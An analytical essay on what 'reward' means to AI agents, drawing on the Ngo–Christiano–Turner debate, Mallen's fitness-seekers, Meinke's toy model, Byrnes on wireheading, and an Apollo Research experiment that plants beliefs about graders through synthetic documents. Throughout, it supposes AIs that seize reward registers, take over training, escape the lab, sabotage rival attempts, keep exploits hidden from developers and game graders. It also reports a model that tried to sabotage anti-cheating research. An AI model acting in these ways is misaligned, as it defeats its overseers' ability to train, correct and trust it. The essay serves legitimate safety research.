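AIXI at least has a clearly marked input. Orseau and Ring removed that too in their 2012 model, in which the environment itself computes the agent. In the MIRI interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau explains the idea as a question: given a realistic environment and a block of memory on some computer in it, which initial setting of the bits would lead to the best expected future? *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) takes a similar approach, treating the agent's inputs, outputs and internal states as regions of the environment's own state.

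Orseau and Ring illustrate their model with a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple local rules. The agent starts as a square of cells, and the utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern, the agent's "heart", survives. Once the grid starts running, the agent and its heart may drift away from the original cells, and the boundary between agent and environment "may quickly blur or disappear."

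If the example uses a reward register instead of a heart, the designers could define utility by a fixed set of cells. This preserves immunity because utility always has a value, but it may lose the reward, since the agent might later be somewhere else and those cells might hold something unrelated to it. The designers could instead let the definition follow the register, but this brings back the translation problem, because they would need a rule for what counts as the same register after it has moved or split in two.

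Copying raises a similar difficulty. Suppose engineers plan to copy an agent that receives its reward as input. The agent knows that tomorrow one copy will receive a reward of 1 and the other 0, and that if it refuses to be copied, it will receive 0.6. It can predict every input on every machine and still not know what to do. It should refuse if it averages the copies' rewards, which makes copying worth 0.5, but accept if it adds them, which makes copying worth 1. AIXI's formula doesn't help, because it allows for only one next input.

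An agent's memory is also part of the world. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring study agents whose memories the environment writes. Such an agent can sometimes prove that its memory is false, for instance by finding an action in it that the agent would never have chosen. An agent that allows for false memories does not know how many steps it has lived through. But Orseau and Ring argue that an environment could deceive a reward agent infinitely often, even one with a reliable clock. In some environments the agent eventually stops exploring and acts predictably, so the environment can write false memories that match its behavior. A knowledge-seeking agent is harder to deceive because its actions remain unpredictable.

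If an agent's memory can be changed, "a function of the history" is ambiguous. Suppose an agent received a reward of 0.2 on each of ten steps, but its memory now shows 1 for each. Its total is 2 by the true history and 10 by the remembered one. For agents that know their memory can change, Orseau and Ring define utility on the memory's current contents. This ensures that utility always has a value, but gives the agent a reason to alter its memory.

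An embedded agent can predict that people will give it new sensors, while AIXI cannot, even in principle, because its set of possible inputs never changes. Suppose engineers replace an agent's single reward field with two, one for speed and one for quality. The old utility function has no value for histories that contain the new fields, so someone has to decide how the new fields relate to the old one. De Blanc's method can't determine this, because it works by matching two models that share the same sensors.

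Some of what affects the agent may not pass through any channel. In a game Soares describes, an agent can take one prize from a box, or do a very heavy computation to crack it open and take all ten. The box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. AIXI's framework cannot represent this, because the heat of the agent's own computation is neither an action nor an input. Soares concludes that a measure of success based on rewards in the input is ill-defined wherever the world does not divide cleanly into agent and environment.

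A defender of immunity could reply that an agent needs no theory of its input, because its code reads a certain address in memory and whatever number is there is the reward. This works for the reward the agent is getting now, but to plan, the agent has to predict which address its code will read next week, on which machine, and whether that code will still count as its own. If it expects to stay on one machine with the same sensors and an intact memory, these questions have only one sensible answer. The answer becomes unclear when a plan would change those things, and a capable agent looking for ways to control its reward would consider many such plans.

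### Four candidates and five changes

The coding agent usually has no reward in its input, so it must think of reward as something in the world from the start. Alex Meinke of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, mentions several things a model could take reward to be: what the grader wants, what will update the model's weights, or the number in a particular memory location. Meinke's definition of a reward-seeking model deliberately leaves this open.

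In ordinary training they all lead to the same behaviour. Here is what happens to them, and to the reward model's output, when the world changes:

| Change | The register's number | The rater's judgement | The reward model's output | Whatever updates my weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company duplicates the register | Two numbers, which could differ | Unaffected | Unaffected | The number that the training program reads |
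| A model replaces the rater | Unaffected | Only what the rater would have said | Unaffected until retraining, then the old or the new version's | Unaffected |
| A fire destroys the servers | No number | Available for any work that survives | None, unless there is a backup | No update |
| The company does not train on the episode | A number, if the script still runs | A judgement, if the rater looks | A score, if someone runs the model | No update |
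| Two copies of the agent run | Two entries | Two judgements | Two scores | One number or both, depending on whether the copies share weights |

None of the four keeps its meaning through every change. The rater's judgement holds up best after the fire but worst when the company stops employing raters. "Whatever updates my weights" holds up well with a second register, since only one of the two is used in the update, but it has no value once training stops.

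Some of these problems are harmless. If two registers always hold the same number, the agent doesn't have to choose between them until it can alter one. An agent could also fill the gaps by working out what would have happened, so if the rater has left, it could aim for the judgement the rater would have given. But that judgement depends on whether the rater would have had ten minutes or a week to study the code, and on whether they would have known that the agent had also edited the tests, so the agent is left with several candidate judgements.

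### Is there a highest reward?

The candidates also have different maximums. The rater's scale stops at 5. An eight-bit register for whole numbers stops at 255, and the usual 64-bit format for decimals goes up to about $1.8\times10^{308}$. If the maximum is the largest number the register can hold, an agent could raise it by installing a bigger register.

Suppose an agent's reward is stored in an eight-bit register, which the agent can safely set to 255. It could instead try to swap in a 16-bit register, which holds up to 65,535. The attempt has a 1% chance of success and otherwise leaves the agent with 0. The expected reward is about 655, so an agent that wants the largest number takes the gamble. An agent that wants the largest share of the possible reward can get all of it with the eight-bit register, so it chooses the safe 255. If rewards in training always ran from 0 to 1, training would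 not have distinguished between these two agents.

Some training methods restrict how far one update can shift the probability of an action, usually to about 20%, so beyond a certain point more reward has no further effect. In *Fitness-Seekers*, a 2026 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Alex Mallen suggests that an agent trained this way might come to want reward only up to a limit if it cares about what updates its weights.

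Other methods make several attempts at the same task, subtract the average reward from each attempt's reward, and divide the result by the standard deviation. If 15 attempts get 0 and one gets $R$, that one's adjusted reward is $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9, whether $R$ is 1 or a million. An agent that aimed at the adjusted reward would gain nothing from a bigger register. But it might gain by sabotaging the other attempts, and Mallen lists reward relative to other attempts among the goals that training could produce.

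### Reward outside training

Once a company releases a model, most of its episodes never enter training. The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised this objection to Cohen and colleagues' argument, and debated it online with Alex Turner and with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop training from human feedback. Ngo argued that reward is not a very natural concept, doesn't apply outside training, and depends on the algorithm even during training.

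Ngo began with the odd consequence that if a released model wants reward and nobody plans to give it any, its first priority should be to persuade people to add the current episode to the training data. It would have no reason to do this if the rewards it could get were worse than no reward, but the point on the reward scale that counts as "no reward" is arbitrary.

Christiano replied that training would discourage this. Suppose a model gives up some reward to make an episode more likely to enter training. In the episodes that do enter training, the model has earned less reward than it could have, so the updates make that behaviour less likely. Training therefore favours a model that maximises reward on the assumption that the episode will enter training.

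Ngo then imagined a model with reliable information that its data will be used for training only if it misbehaves badly. He argued that a model that maximised reward conditional on being in training would misbehave just enough to be included. Christiano answered that the misbehaviour would itself get a low reward, so training would teach the model to ignore its influence on which episodes are included. Christiano seems right about the direction of the updates, but a model that has seen no such cases in training could still reason as Ngo describes.

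Christiano also proposed that, in an episode nobody trains on, reward means what the model would have received if the episode had been picked for training. Companies often train on a random sample of what their released models do. If a company picks 1% of episodes at random, this definition gives a clear answer for the other 99%, because the draw has no other effect on the episode. It doesn't settle the choice between the four candidates, since a sampled episode would have had a register entry, a reward model's output and perhaps a rater's judgement.

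Ngo listed some versions of the goal that agree in training and come apart later:

- A model that wants the highest proportion of possible reward might rewrite the training algorithm to look only one step ahead, get a perfect reward for that step and stop.
- A model that wants to avoid low rewards on the particular computers used in training might destroy those computers.
- A model that wants to impress the program that scores it might rewrite that program to give high scores, then stop.
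- A model that wants high reward for itself in this episode might seek power but never make copies of itself, and eventually fall apart.

Ngo did not think any of these especially likely, but meant them to show that getting a high reward by doing tasks differs in kind from getting it by taking over the training process, and that a model that learns to do the first won't necessarily go on to do the second.

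Christiano responded that the differences hardly matter in practice. In all four cases the model seizes some control and does something bad after release. If the company caught this and trained the model to stop, the result could be a model that seizes control and keeps it. As far as Christiano could tell, pretty much all the other ways of extending reward beyond training led to the same outcome, whether they were based on reward's physical implementation, what the updates select for, or what would have happened.

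Turner raised a harder case, in which a model copies itself to a server outside the laboratory and the laboratory then blows up. The register no longer exists and nobody is training the model, so Turner asked what the reward for this episode would be. Christiano agreed that such situations are ambiguous but said they don't undermine the argument, which requires only that reward have a clear meaning in typical episodes. Turner accepted that the question "what if the company had sampled this?" makes sense for something like an AI research assistant.

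Christiano's reading gives reward a definite value in most of what a released model does today, so it is wrong to say that reward means nothing outside training. The claim that the versions converge covers only whether a model would seize control. Ngo's four models would do different things with that control, from stopping after one step to destroying a set of computers. Anyone who wanted to bargain with such a model, or predict what it would do next, would need to know which version of reward the model had. The appeal to further training also works only while people can still retrain the model.

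Turner's case is rare now, but a model that considers taking over its training process has to evaluate similar futures before it acts. To say what reward the escaped model would have received, one has to imagine that the laboratory still exists, and the answer depends on what else one imagines. Staff who discovered the escape would presumably give the model a low score, while a register under the model's control could hold the maximum. "Reward" is therefore hardest to define for the plans that worry people most.

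*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) similarly describes the approval that the model was tracking as "undefined" when no grader is present. Its definition of a grader includes a monitor that watches a released model, so the end of training doesn't always leave a model without a grader.

### How far ahead, and for whom?

Another ambiguity concerns how much reward the agent cares about. Mallen groups several goals under the name "fitness-seeking" because each would lead an agent to do well in training, and argues that anyone who finds one plausible should take the others seriously. An agent might want a high reward on the current episode, or it might care only about the return on its current action, which is what reinforces that action. Or it might want influence on deployment, which means being the version the company selects to do its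 work.

Mallen defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward, which need not match a single conversation. If a model writes some code and then gets a separate reward for reviewing it honestly, the writing and the reviewing are different episodes. Episode length matters a great deal for safety. A model that has to finish one small task before its reward arrives has little time to seize anything, while a model that regards its whole deployment as one episode might have months.

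An agent might want a high total reward for the episode, or only a high return on its current action. When a single reward arrives at the end, as is standard for language models, the return on each action equals the reward for the episode, so training doesn't distinguish the two goals. They diverge when an overseer scores each action separately, as in MONA, and the next action's score doesn't count towards the current action's return. Suppose an action lowers its own score by 0.3 but raises the next action's score by 0.5. An agent that wants a high total for the episode would take that action, but an agent that cares only about the return on its current action would not.

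What Mallen calls an honest test can distinguish a model that wants reward on the episode from one that wants influence on deployment. Developers truthfully offer the model full control of its own training process in a sealed environment and watch what it does. A model that wants reward should set its reward to the maximum, even if it knows the developers will then refuse to release it, whereas a model that wants influence should leave the reward alone. The test works only if the model believes the offer, and a model that has read about how companies test AI systems has reason to doubt it.

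Influence on deployment also has a clearer meaning than reward when nobody trains on an episode, since a released model affects the world either way. Mallen sees "genuine ambiguity" about what a model that wants only reward on the current episode would do if its world model contained no such reward. Developers might remove this ambiguity by continuing to train the model after release. If they don't, Mallen thinks it quite plausible that the model would act as though it were still in training.

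Models could vary in how strongly they assume they are in training. Suppose a model thinks there is a 2% chance that it is in training, and it can either get a reward it values at 1 or satisfy another motive it values at 0.1. If it weights the reward by that chance, the reward is worth only 0.02, so it pursues the other motive. If it always reasons as though it were in training, it pursues the reward. Training gives some advantage to the model that always assumes it is in training, because the other might try less hard for reward when it wrongly thinks that training is over. Mallen notes that this advantage may be small if models in training are rarely so confident that training is over.

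Mallen also doubts that these goals would survive much reflection, because concepts such as reward and return apply poorly in many situations. An agent that fully controlled its reward process, or could reach the stars, might find little use for them. This conjecture connects two of the tests of a stable target, because an agent that finds its goal has no clear meaning in the situations it now cares about might drop the goal instead of repairing it.

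A reward-seeking agent's goal also depends on whose reward it cares about. A language model can run as thousands of instances with the same weights, and an instance might care about reward for all of them, not just for its own episode. Suppose a model has cheated on a task and, in a separate episode, can earn reward by confessing honestly. It should confess if it cares only about reward in that episode, but if it also cares about future instances, it might keep quiet so that the developers don't fix the flaw it exploited. Training favours the narrower goal in this setup, because a model that keeps quiet scores worse.

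The pressure disappears if episodes never affect one another. A model may also start training with a broad idea of itself, since much of the text it has learned from refers to an AI system by a single name, as though all its instances were one individual. Meinke points to a model that had learned to cheat in training and then tried to sabotage research on preventing such cheating. Meinke's interpretation is that the model wanted future instances of itself to get reward easily, though Meinke calls this mild evidence.

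Meinke adds that some common kinds of training also encourage this. A model working on a long task may delegate parts of it to copies of itself, or may have to replace its record of the work with a summary and continue from that. To do well, it has to treat those other instances as on its side. Meinke expects current training to include much more of this cooperation than competition between instances.

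By Mallen's definition, though, copies that share a reward belong to the same episode. A model that cares only about its own episode would also help them, so success on such tasks is not evidence that a model cares about anything beyond its episode. The model might learn to help instances that share its reward or to help its copies in general, and its behaviour would differ only when it meets a copy with a separate reward.

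## Would a trained agent come to aim at reward, or fall back on it?

How far ahead a reward-seeking agent looks, and which of its copies it seeks reward for, matter only if training produces agents that want reward. Ring and Orseau could take this for granted because they wrote reward into their agent's utility function. Cohen used "reward" for whatever the agent is trying to maximise, so the agent wants reward by definition. But nobody writes a utility function for a neural network, or can read one off its weights, so whether the network wants reward depends on what training has done to it.

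### Turner's argument

Alex Turner's 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target" gives reasons to doubt that training usually makes an agent aim at reward. Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without reward. He did not expect training to produce such agents by default.

Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot drops litter in a bin, and each press triggers an update to the robot. Just before the press, the robot was recognising a wrapper, reaching for it and steering towards the bin. The update makes those computations more likely in similar situations. If the robot wasn't thinking about reward at the time, the update doesn't strengthen thoughts about reward. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" suggests something pleasant that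 the robot receives.

Suppose the robot then learns what the button does. It can predict that pressing the button would make it press again, until it cared about little else. But its past updates have made it care about litter, and a robot that cared only about the button would leave the litter on the ground. Pressing the button is therefore a bad plan by its present values. Turner thinks people avoid addictive drugs for much the same reason. Turner's collaborator Quintin Pope added that the robot might still want control of the button, to stop anyone else from changing its values. So an agent that seizes its reward button may not be seeking reward.

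Some learning algorithms provably reach the best possible policy for their reward function, but only under certain conditions, including thorough exploration. If the most rewarding act in the world were to take cocaine on another continent, an agent that met those conditions would eventually go there and take it. These proofs seem to contradict Turner, who replies that real agents don't explore this thoroughly, and that a robot that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

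A looser version of the objection is that training selects for high reward, so it should produce agents that want high reward. Turner answers with the same comparison to evolution that Cohen's interviewers made, and adds that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. For example, a robot that wants litter in bins and a robot that wants button presses score the same as long as the button is pressed every time a piece of litter goes in a bin.

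Turner limited the claim to model-free methods, which adjust the agent's behaviour directly and don't build a model of the world to plan with. The argument doesn't apply to AIXI, which is a reward maximiser by definition. Turner also expected generally intelligent agents to care about reward to some extent, as people care about pleasure, but not as their main goal.

The AI researcher Sam Ringer made a similar case by describing training from the model's side. The model wakes up with no memories, takes some actions and falls unconscious. The next time it wakes, it is slightly more likely to take certain actions. No one ever gives it anything. Ringer compares this to asking 100 dogs to sit and breeding only the ones that do, without giving any of them a biscuit.

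Readers found the comparison between training and dog breeding too simple. Breeders don't need to know how a dog's brain produces sitting, whereas the usual training methods calculate which changes to the agent's weights would raise the reward. Many methods also train part of the agent, called a value function, to predict reward, and this part may share weights with the part that chooses actions.

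Ringer also thought it obvious that a model would not learn the goal "get more reward", because it never sees the reward. That doesn't follow, because an agent can have a goal without ever observing whether it is met. Paul Christiano, in the debate with Richard Ngo, noted that people want to leave a legacy, although they won't be there to observe it.

### A planner inside a method that doesn't plan

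A model-free method can also produce an agent that plans. The writer Gwern Branwen illustrates this with a machine that has two arms, one of which pays out. A simple network with no input learns to pull the left arm and keeps pulling it after someone swaps the arms. A second network has a memory and receives a record of its past rewards. If the same method trains this network while the arms occasionally swap, it learns to notice swaps. Even after training ends and its weights are fixed, it will pull the wrong arm a few times after a swap and then switch.

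The second network has in effect learned to weigh evidence. Suppose the good arm pays 80% of the time and the bad arm 20%, so a failure is four times as likely on the bad arm. If the chance that someone has just swapped the arms starts at 1 in 1,000, five failures in a row multiply the odds of a swap by $4^5=1{,}024$. A swap is then slightly more likely than not, so the network should change arms.

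Gwern's example shows that the training method doesn't determine what kind of agent it produces. The example doesn't show that the network would pass Turner's test, because getting the payout is the task on this machine. The network also receives its past rewards as input, which the coding agent usually doesn't.

### When the task and the grader disagree

Turner's reply to the selection argument assumes that the behaviour that earns high reward is also the behaviour that does the task. Christiano argued that the two will often differ in training because human judgements are imperfect. When they differ, an agent that does what the grader will reward scores higher than one that only does the task.

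Suppose the rater can be fooled on 5 out of every 100 programming tasks. On the other 95, an agent that cares about the code and an agent that cares about the rating both get a reward of 0.8. On the five where the rater can be fooled, the first agent submits an incomplete solution, says so, and gets 0.3. The second submits something that looks finished and gets 0.9. Their average rewards are 0.775 and 0.805, so training slightly favours the second agent.

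An agent could close this gap without any general interest in ratings, just by learning to hide errors when it is stuck. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) calls a collection of such habits a kludge, and gives hardcoding test answers and flattering the user as examples. Christiano accepted that a reward-optimising agent may do little better than "various soups of heuristics", and put the chances at about even. Ajeya Cotra, whose forecast of an AI takeover Ngo had criticised, also thought it about 50% likely that models would care about some version of reward.

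Christiano's argument is stronger against the idea that a trained agent would care only about the task than for the idea that it would want reward. As the grader's mistakes become more varied, a kludge of separate habits needs more habits to cover them, and an agent gains more by thinking about the grader directly.

### Is reward hard to learn as a goal?

Ngo expected models to learn other goals first, because a model bases its decisions on what it receives during an episode, such as text or video, and that usually doesn't include reward. Ngo compared this to people, who find it easier to care about their children than about their genes. Christiano replied that people evolved without knowing about genes, but models will understand reward while they are in training, and a value function is even trained to predict it.

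Another participant pointed out that reward comes after the decision it depends on. When a model in a video game decides where to go, a gold coin may already be on the screen, but the reward for reaching it doesn't exist yet. Training might therefore make the model want coins first. If the model later learned to predict reward perfectly, it would have no reason to stop wanting coins, even though coins were only a rough guide to reward.

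Ngo added that a model with some other long-term goal might still seek reward to avoid being changed. Once it understood reward, it could adopt this strategy more easily than a new goal. It would then behave in training just like a model that wanted reward for its own sake. Ngo most doubted that a model would come to want reward for its own sake over long periods beyond the current episode.

People are the main example of learners that came to care about many things besides reward, but Turner and Christiano disagreed about how strong this evidence is. Turner guessed that if reinforcement learners usually cared about reward, there would be only a 20% chance of people caring about the real world as they do. Assuming the chance would be 80% if such learners usually cared about other things, the human example multiplies the odds against reward-seeking by four, which raises a 50% probability to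 80%. Christiano thought it should shift the odds by less than 10%, which would raise a 50% probability to at most about 52%. He argued that evolution combined reinforcement learning with many other mechanisms and could choose which kind to use, so people would probably care about the world whether or not reinforcement learners usually care about reward.

### One goal for every environment

Another reason to expect reward-seeking is that every environment reinforces it. An agent that learns to write software, solve equations and book flights could acquire separate motives for each task, or the single goal of scoring well. Alex Mallen argues in the essay on fitness-seekers for Redwood Research that training may favour the single goal for this reason. Turner had noted in 2022 that a broad range of tasks might have this effect.

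However, the single goal need not be reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) points out that agents can do well in training whether they want reward, have a patchwork of learned habits, or have an almost arbitrary long-term goal. Like an agent that wants reward, an agent with a long-term goal has one motive that covers every task. Mallen thinks it might lose out because it needs an extra step of reasoning, roughly "seek reward only while that serves my goal". If seeking reward always serves the goal during training, the agent never uses that condition, which may gradually disappear.

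Meinke (2026), in *Physics of RL*, built a small mathematical model of when reward-seeking spreads. Let $p$ be the probability that a model reasons about reward in a given episode. Let $s$ be its average reward when it does so, and $l$ its average reward when it relies on skills specific to that environment. Its expected reward is then

$$\bar R=p\,s+(1-p)\,l$$

Each of these quantities lies between 0 and 1, and in Meinke's model each depends on an adjustable number through an S-shaped curve. Training moves each number in the direction that raises $\bar R$. If all of them are equally easy to change, the pressure on reward-seeking and the pressure on local skill are

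$$p(1-p)(s-l)\qquad\text{and}\qquad(1-p)\,l\,(1-l)$$

Suppose a model reasons about reward in one episode out of 1,000, and doing so raises its average reward in those episodes from 0.3 to 0.5. The training pressure toward reward-seeking is then about 0.0002, while the pressure toward local skill is about 0.21. Local skill therefore improves about a thousand times faster and can overtake reward-seeking before reward-seeking becomes common.

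If the model trains in 1,000 environments and a habit of reasoning about reward carries over fully from each to the others, the pressures on that habit add up to about 0.2. If local skills don't carry over at all, the pressure on each is still 0.21, so reward-seeking now spreads about as fast as any one local skill improves. A model that starts out reasoning about reward less often would need more environments to reach this point. Meinke's simulations, which covered up to 10,000 environments, show the same pattern.

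The simulations assume that reasoning about reward helps on average, and that it transfers between environments at least as well as local skill does. Without that advantage, adding environments would not have the same effect. Meinke also notes that reward-seeking might not develop even in an infinitely long training run, because a model could in principle memorise a good action for every situation. The toy model is most useful for identifying what to measure in real models, such as how often they reason about reward before training begins.

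### What Turner withdrew

That starting frequency became important to Turner's own case. In the 2022 essay, he imagined a robot that puts away litter in a blue room. Early in training, he argued, the robot would have no more reason to think "if I put this away, I will get reward" than "if I put this away, the wall will be blue." Training could not strengthen a thought the robot never had, and by the time it understood reward, it would already have other goals.

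In 2025, Turner withdrew this argument as it applies to language models, which have read about reward and reinforcement learning before their own reinforcement begins. Thoughts about reward can therefore be present from the first update. This matters because, as Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) describes, training has a rich-get-richer tendency, so what a model learns can depend heavily on the strategies it tries at the start.

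Turner kept the main claim but considered reward optimisation more likely than in 2022. Turner argued that what people call reward hacking in language models is almost always specification gaming, whereas the original essay was about agents that want the reward signal itself. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" might want reward, or it might only be using reward as a clue to what the task requires.

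Turner also predicts that reinforcement learning will not spontaneously turn a system into a reward optimiser, and would accept a peer-reviewed paper, a technical report from a major laboratory or a credible replication as evidence that it had. The prediction doesn't cover reward optimisers that developers make on purpose. Turner suggests they could do this by telling a language model to complete tasks in order to maximise a numerical reward, then training it on the results with that instruction removed.

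The predictions concern agents whose main goal is reward. An agent with reward as just one of several motives would not contradict Turner, but it could still be dangerous if the other motives stopped guiding its behavior.

### When the other goals lose their object

An ontological crisis could have that effect. Suppose training has left a warehouse robot with two goals, a strong one about crates and a weak one about reward, so that it values a plan at

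$$V=0.9\,C+0.1\,R$$

where $C$ is the share of crates it stacks and $R$ is its reward. The robot then adopts a physics with no crates in it, and treats the missing term as zero for every plan:

| Plan | $C$ | $R$ | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack the crates | 1 | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.08 |
| Seize the reward register | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The robot cares no more about reward than before, but it now prefers to seize the register because reward is the only term left to determine its choice.

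Researchers have written about goals that lose their object and about wireheading, but hardly anything about whether the first leads to the second. The robot's collapse is an inference from the two literatures, and it depends on three conditions. The agent must already value reward to some extent, "reward" must still refer to one thing in the new world model, and none of the agent's present values may give it reason to resist the change.

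Even a crude translation of the old goal would prevent the collapse. If the robot finds patterns in its new physics that keep just 3% of the value it placed on crates, stacking is worth 0.107, slightly more than seizing the register, which is still worth 0.10. De Blanc's method of translating goals, though flawed, would usually preserve more than that. The collapse therefore requires the old goal to fail almost completely, or the interest in reward to be stronger than in this example.

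**Does the agent already value reward?** If the robot gives no weight to reward, losing the crates leaves it with no preference between plans, so it has no reason to seize the register. Knowing that the reward channel exists doesn't change that. In *Reward button alignment* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who studies AI designs modelled on the brain, argues that telling an AI about a physical button that gives it reward would not make it want the button pressed. The AI would need to experience a few presses, just as people become addicted to drugs by taking them, not by hearing about them. He thinks a few would be enough, since one delicious meal can motivate someone to book another table and work out which bus to take.

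To make an AI work for button presses, Byrnes would first remove its other drives, or at least make them much weaker than its drive for the button, so that they don't compete with it. Byrnes compares the result to clinical depression, in which music, company and curiosity lose their appeal. An agent whose other goals no longer had anything to pursue would presumably be in a similar state by accident. An interest in reward that had never affected its behaviour could then start to guide it.

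Such an agent might not want reward itself. Byrnes distinguishes wanting someone to press the reward button from wanting the reward, just as wanting to eat when hungry differs from wanting the reward that eating brings. The AI learns to value a noticeable event that reliably comes just before its reward. An agent that fell back on such a goal would pursue button presses, good test results or a rater's approval.

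An agent could also have pursued reward only as a means to another goal. If the object of that goal no longer existed, the agent should stop seeking reward. Mallen's point about unused reasoning suggests an exception. If the reasoning that linked reward to the original goal has faded from disuse, the agent already seeks reward for its own sake, and its behaviour need not change when the original goal fails. Ngo also allowed that a model might gradually move from using reward as a means to wanting it as an end.

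If the robot adopts a physics that has no crates, that physics may have no registers either. The robot would then need to translate its goal about reward too, and it might find several candidates for what counts as reward, as the coding agent does when someone copies its log. Reward might be easier to translate than a richer goal, such as the number of souls saved, because a number in a machine can be described more exactly. But this depends on the goal and on the new theory. If the robot learned that its register had never affected its training, that would undermine its belief about reward without affecting its belief about crates.

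As long as training continues, reward shapes the agent regardless of its goals or whether it has a concept of reward. A robot with no working goal would still act somehow, and training would strengthen whatever behavior happened to earn reward. The robot might acquire a new goal in terms of its new understanding of physics, such as certain patterns in certain places. That goal would be a new proxy for reward, learned much as the robot first learned to value crates, though from the outside the robot would seem to have gone back to aiming at reward.

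Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification and the systems that measure their utility from corruption. Like Hibbard's agent, such a system judges a proposed change by its present goal. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips would only damage its instruments by writing a large number into its measuring system.

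*How likely is wireheading* suggests, in an argument it calls speculative, that many agents will avoid faking their reward signals, either because they don't know how or because they realise it would serve their current values badly. *AI prediction case study 5* assesses Omohundro's thesis and objects that the thesis needs further assumptions before it applies to AI systems in general. People don't maximise expected utility and often don't try to become more rational, although the thesis seems to predict that they would.

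Even if Omohundro is right, this protection may fail when an agent's world model changes. The paperclip maker resists wireheading because it would mean fewer paperclips, and it would lose that reason if "paperclip" no longer referred to anything in its world model. It could still resist if it had foreseen the change and prepared for it, perhaps by keeping its old world model to judge plans, or if it had other values that the new model didn't undermine. Someone who stops believing in souls usually still cares about friends and work, and still dislikes being addicted to things. An agent with many separate values therefore seems less likely to fall back on seeking reward than an agent with one, since a new model would have to undermine all of them at once.

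### Would a reward-seeker stay one?

An agent that aimed at reward, or at something close to it, might later change targets. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025) explains why more knowledge need not cause this change. In the agents it describes, the value function judges a plan before the agent acts, while the reward function only corrects the value function afterwards. This is how people can turn down an addictive drug that they would find rewarding. Some people even alter their own rewards, as when a person with an alcohol problem takes disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant.

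A reader challenged this in the comments on that essay, arguing that a very simple agent might enjoy videos of its reward button, and a smarter one would want the real button. But an agent only slightly smarter still would notice the wire behind the button and start to care about that. Hoping that an agent would stop at exactly the right point seemed too delicate to the reader.

Byrnes answered that the video and the wire are different cases. No reward follows when the agent watches a video, so its value function learns that videos aren't the real thing. If it short-circuited the wire, reward would follow, and it would want to do that again. But it would first have to choose to touch the wire, and at that point its value function still favours the button. Short-circuiting the wire would destroy what the agent values most and stop it from caring about the button. Byrnes thinks this preference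 could survive reflection, because it isn't based on a false belief.

Cohen's agent, which held a sheet of paper in front of its camera, would have touched the wire, because it was unsure what its reward was and an easy test would help it find out. Byrnes's agent already values the button and has no such question to answer. A real system resembles Cohen's agent if it treats its goals as guesses about reward, and Byrnes's if it treats them simply as its goals, as Turner's litter robot does.

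An agent that would never choose to touch the wire could still do so by accident. Suppose 1,000 copies share weights that are still being updated, and each copy has one chance in 100,000 per day of short-circuiting its wire. The chance that at least one does so within a year is about 97%, and the resulting update would affect every copy. Turner advised keeping the button away from an AI until it can predict what pressing it would do. According to Byrnes, designers would need to protect every part of the reward channel that the agent might stumble on.

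Commenters on *Reward button alignment* doubted that a button-seeking agent would keep its goal as it became more intelligent, since people with addictions often want to stop wanting the drug or to find a better one. Byrnes replied that the wish to stop comes from their other drives, which the plan removes. He also argued that an agent that looked for better buttons would press some, get no reward and lose interest. This reply works as long as the agent can learn by trial and error, but it doesn't cover irreversible acts, such as an agent rewriting its own values because it is mistaken about what it likes. Byrnes accepts that nobody can predict well what an agent would do in such cases, and calls the plan terrible.

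Another commenter asked which values would remain after the agent examined them. To predict button presses, the agent would have learned to favour many things that usually lead to them, such as gaining knowledge and resources, or seeing a person walk towards the button. On reflection, it might decide that these were only means, or that it also valued them for their own sake, in which case its target would have widened to include power and information. Mallen also doubts that a goal like reward would survive much reflection, but neither has a worked-out theory of how an agent would decide.

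Developers might also change the target without meaning to. Mallen argues that they will probably notice an agent that wants reward on the current episode, because it has little reason to hide what it does once it has secured the reward. Training against that behaviour may produce an agent that no longer seeks reward, or one that wants influence on deployment. The second kind is harder to detect and more likely to seek lasting control. A company racing its competitors would have to choose between releasing a model it knows to be misaligned, training harder against the warning signs, and falling behind.

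## What do language models do when they know they are graded?

A model whose goal is to please its grader will behave the same as one whose goal is to do what its developers intended, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended. To tell them apart, researchers have to create situations where the two goals lead to different behaviour. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI did this by changing what a model believed about its grader and checking whether its behaviour changed too.

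A model is reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model can cheat without being reward-seeking in this sense. For example, it might have learned to mark difficult tests as "skip" without thinking about a grader.

### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

The obvious way to test whether a model seeks reward is to state the grader's preference in the prompt, but a capable model may suspect a test. In one transcript, a model called the stated preference a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership instead. Another model sided with users because it expected graders to reward that, so it was seeking reward while appearing not to.

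The team therefore trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as company style guides, news articles and meeting transcripts, written as though some claim about the grader were true. The documents describe what the grader prefers but never show an AI acting on those preferences, so a model can't copy the behaviour from them.

A model's response to a single belief about its grader is hard to interpret. Suppose a model learns that its grader prefers Python list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists, to ordinary loops. If it starts writing comprehensions, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and wrote comprehensions.

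So each model learns about two parties who disagree. In one copy, the grader $G$ prefers a feature $f$ and another party $D$ prefers its opposite. In the other copy, their preferences are swapped. The measure is the difference between the two copies:

$$\text{gap}=R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

Here $R$ is the share of solutions that have the feature. If the first copy uses comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that used comprehensions often but was unaffected by either party would have a gap of zero.

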